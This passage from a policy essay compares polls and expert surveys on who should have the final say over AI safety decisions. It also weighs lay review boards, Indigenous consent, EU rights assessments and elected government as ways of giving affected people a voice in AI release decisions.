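The polling firm Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) comes closest to asking who should accept the evidence. It questioned 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, a week after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. In a safety dispute, 49 per cent thought the government "should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree". Only 15 per cent chose the companies, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and 35 per cent were not sure. The question included a reason to side with the companies but none to side with the government, so the wording probably didn't inflate the government's lead. Support for the government was almost the same among Democrats (53 per cent) and Republicans (52 per cent).

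Other pollsters asked related questions. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) covers who should set safety standards and check them. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll on who should oversee AI. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey on whom people trust to make decisions about AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* describes a British survey on safety oversight.

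| Survey | Sample | Question | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Who has the final say in a safety dispute? | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Who sets safety standards and checks compliance? | Federal government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 US registered voters | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, nobody about 10% |
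| Anthropic, late 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, March 2025 | 3,513 UK residents | Who should oversee AI safety? | Government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone: over 75% |

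The industry leads the Fox News poll only because the pollsters split government into three options (states, Congress and the president), which together got 61 per cent.

In Anthropic's survey, only 20 per cent trusted the federal government, yet 71 per cent wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI. People can distrust officials and still prefer them to a company that profits from the launch. Independent experts ranked highest by a wide margin, though the term could cover a university scientist, a government tester or an auditor paid by the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found a similar order when it asked Americans who should determine how such systems develop. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above technology companies.

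People were much less sure about a real case. When Verasight asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine if "the model" was safe, 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic.

In the same survey, 81 per cent supported letting the federal government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk", compared with the 49 per cent who would give the government the final say. One reason for the gap is that the question about blocking had no "not sure" option. That question also covered only cases where a risk had already been found, whereas the June dispute was about whether Amazon's bypass showed a serious risk.

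Preferences also vary with what the AI is for. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment, found that people favoured government over private authority for AI in policing but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. Majority support for government control of "AI" in general may therefore be a poor guide to what people want for hiring software.

### When the question names a cost

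Support for pre-release checks could be shallow if people forget that checks take time. The AI Policy Institute asked several questions that stated both the objections and the benefits. The last column excludes people who were not sure, which makes the results easier to compare with Verasight's.

| Proposal | Cost named in the question | Support | Against | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
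| Government experts test models before release | Government influence over companies, slower American AI development | 59% | 23% | 72% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65% | 19% | 77% |
| Required rather than voluntary government review | None | 65% | 22% | 75% |
| Companies must run safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 85% |
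| Independent third-party review before deployment (Verasight) | None | 89% | 12% | No "not sure" option |

Mentioning a downside did not clearly reduce support, but the comparison is imperfect because the question that mentioned none came right after two that had listed several. Support may depend more on who does the testing. Among the institute's four questions, support was lowest for having government experts test the models and highest for legally requiring companies to test them, although the two questions also differed in other ways.

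These voters came from online panels that people choose to join. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also shows an age gap, with only 50 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 preferring required review to voluntary review.

*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89 per cent of 1,928 UK adults agreed AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". In a question that did not mention delay, 82 per cent supported mandatory safety testing. Parker is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants approval before sale. The figures may also overstate support, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them and few would defend unsafe products. Still, only 38 per cent in the same survey thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

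The most careful survey comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 US adults read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, all checked by experts from both sides. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79 per cent wanted AI that makes life-changing decisions, such as those in hiring or health care, to pass a government test before use, compared with 81 per cent in 2024.

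All of these drawbacks are abstract. Nobody asked people whether they would wait six months longer for a cancer drug, or leave a hospital's software undefended, while an agency examined a model. Pollsters could find out by describing such a delay to a random half of their sample. Verasight split its sample this way in June, telling one half that a plan for public ownership of AI shares came from Senator Bernie Sanders and the other half that it came from an unnamed senator. Support was 64 per cent with his name and 69 per cent without it.

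Few surveys ask about full approval, but Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports one that does. In that survey, 73 per cent backed a package of safety measures plus approval by a government board before deployment, and 7 per cent preferred no regulation. In the June poll, 78 per cent backed a package of safety measures with no approval board, and 8 per cent preferred no regulation. The similar results suggest that people were mostly rejecting the unregulated option, so they are weak evidence of support for the board itself.

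### What experts said about outside audits

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reported a survey on what the leading AI developers should do. It was sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of the respondents, 98 per cent agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess a model's risks before deployment, and the same share agreed that developers should commission third-party audits.

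That was before governments had tested many frontier models, and the researchers chose whom to invite, so the result is mainly of historical interest. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a somewhat newer survey by Uuk and colleagues, asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing risk. The experts included specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons and discrimination. The three measures with the broadest support were third-party audits before deployment, risk assessments before deployment, and a combined measure of reporting safety incidents and sharing security information.

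Neither survey establishes who should accept the results. An expert could agree with every statement about audits and still want the chief executive to make the final decision. Under the 2023 statement, the developer commissions the audit, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

### Lay members of research ethics boards

Survey answers don't bind anyone, but medical research gives outsiders a vote. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded studies on people before they begin. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are non-scientific and at least one with no tie to the institution, either directly or through close family. One person, such as a retired teacher who lives nearby, can meet both requirements.

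At a full meeting, the board decides by a majority of the members present, and it cannot approve a study unless at least one of them is a non-scientist. A non-scientist, such as a teacher, can therefore ask awkward questions before anyone is at risk and vote on the study, but four scientists can outvote her.

A lay member of a review board may have less influence than her vote suggests. Lidz and colleagues observed board meetings at US medical institutions for a 2012 study and found that community members played a smaller part in the discussion than other members. Some of the non-scientists and outside members whom Sengupta and Lo interviewed in 2003 felt that the scientists intimidated or did not respect them. Neither study could show whether boards with more active lay members approve safer research.

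The volunteers usually have a stronger right, since each must give informed consent and can leave at any time. The board can permit a study, but each person can still refuse to take part, even if their representatives approved it.

### Indigenous consent

Some groups can refuse collectively. Under the principle of free, prior and informed consent, a government or company should explain the likely effects of a decision to an Indigenous people and seek their agreement, without pressure, before making it. The principle appears in the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not itself a binding treaty.

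Whether Indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent amounts to a veto depends on the project and the country. For mines, dams and similar projects, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples requires states to consult them "in order to obtain" consent, which many governments read as a duty to seek consent. The declaration is stricter about moving people off their land or storing hazardous materials there, which it forbids without their consent.

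Courts have also differed on whether affected groups can block a project. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Suriname must obtain the Saramaka people's consent to large projects with a major impact on their territory. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2004 that the duty to consult gives Indigenous groups no veto over what happens on land they claim but have not yet proved to be theirs.

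The traditional owners of Aboriginal land in Australia's Northern Territory have something closer to a real veto. If they refuse, their land council can block a mineral exploration licence, normally for five years. The national government can override the refusal by declaring that the national interest requires the project.

These rights apply to a people with its own institutions and a defined territory. Members may still disagree about who speaks for them, and a company may negotiate with whichever leaders are most willing to sign. For most AI systems, there is no such territory or institution to start from.

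### Three attempts in AI

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they face, and describe the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. The organisation then sends the results to a market surveillance authority. The requirement is due to take effect in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

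Affected people are the subject of this assessment, but they have no right to take part in it or refuse it. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, suggests involving their representatives where appropriate. This is optional, like the consultations in the EU's code of practice. An ordinary private employer that buys a hiring tool usually doesn't have to do the assessment.

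In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for how a chatbot should behave. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept the statements that had support across different groups of voters, and turned them into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

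Anthropic trained one small model on each version. The publicly drafted version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to Claude 3's constitution. But participants did not vote on whether to release a model or how much risk was tolerable, and the researchers chose the sample, the rules for combining votes and the final wording.

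*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025), by Manheim and colleagues, proposes a standing board to keep developing and updating auditing methods, mainly because fixed standards would multiply, conflict and go out of date. A seat on such a board could let a patients' group insist that auditors test for harms to patients. The group would be consulted and have some influence over the rules, but it could not reject a particular system, because the board would govern how auditors work and leave the release decision to others.

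### A hiring tool and a frontier model

Suppose a company wants to use AI to rank 2,000 applicants for 50 jobs. It has every applicant's email address, so it can tell them about the tool and offer a human review instead. If 200 people choose the review and each one takes 15 minutes, the company needs 50 hours of staff time. One applicant's refusal doesn't stop the company from using the tool for the others.

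Even here, consent has limits. An applicant who needs the job may worry that refusing will make them look difficult. Applicants also can't tell from a single rejection that the tool turns down people over 50 twice as often as younger people. Finding that out requires data on all the applicants and the skill to analyse it.

A representative body can give affected people a say. In Germany, a works council elected by a company's employees must consent to guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines that AI helped to draw up. If the council and the employer cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides. But the council represents people who already work there, whose interests may differ from those of applicants.

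Suppose a frontier model could help criminals attack hospitals. The developer can't list the future patients, and those patients couldn't protect themselves by refusing to use the model. Their refusal would protect them only if it stopped the release for everyone.

Giving each person the right to block a release becomes unworkable as the number of people grows. Suppose one person in 10,000 would refuse any AI system whatever the evidence. With 2,000 applicants, the chance that all of them agree is about 82 per cent. Among 260 million American adults, about 26,000 would refuse, and each of them could block every release.

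### A veto, a seat, an appeal or an elected government

A veto therefore suits people who can refuse for themselves, or a defined group with a recognised way of deciding. Soldiers are such a group, which is why the US military can require a user representative's agreement to serious risks. A veto for "the public" would in practice belong to whichever organisation the law designated to speak for it. That organisation could protect people whom officials ignored, but it could also count only the harm from releasing a model and overlook patients who would benefit from it.

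Giving affected groups seats on a board avoids the risk that one objector blocks a release, and lets their representatives see evidence that the public cannot. The value of these seats depends on how many votes they carry, who appoints the members and whether somebody pays for expert advice. Experience with the review boards suggests that one part-time outsider among specialists will often have little effect. A consumer group on a standards committee can face the same problem and may have no vote.

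An appeal works best after a decision about a particular person, such as a rejected applicant who can point to an error in her record and ask for another look. EU data protection law already lets people contest many significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and the AI Act will add a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems. The British survey of March 2025 found support for a right to appeal AI-based decisions, according to the news site DIGIT. But if someone uses a frontier model in an attack, an appeal afterwards would come too late for the victims.

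A law could allow an earlier appeal by letting a patients' group ask a court or a second panel to review a regulator's approval before launch. Such an appeal needs a published decision with reasons, which the US process of 2026 did not provide. It also needs a short deadline and a rule about who may bring a case, or rivals could use appeals to delay one another.

Elected government is the only one of the four that gives nearly every adult citizen a formal share in the decision without needing everyone's agreement. A legislature can decide how much risk is tolerable, and voters can remove its members. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which Democratic and Republican voters both thought the American public should decide AI's future, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. The poll was for an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the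 AI industry had opposed, and one of the answers it offered was much more attractive than the other.

The same poll asked 1,502 registered voters which issues they cared about, and AI came last of 13. A politician who handles AI releases badly can still win easily on prices or health care, so voters exert little pressure on any single release through elections. Elections also work slowly, while a developer may replace its model within three months. Public criteria and a recorded decision would at least let voters, journalists and opposition politicians see what an official had accepted on their behalf.

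People in other countries cannot vote for anyone responsible for a US agency's approval of a model, even if the model harms them. For example, criminals could use an approved model to attack a hospital in Lyon. The EU's AI Office, the patients' nearest representative, could step in only after the model's launch.
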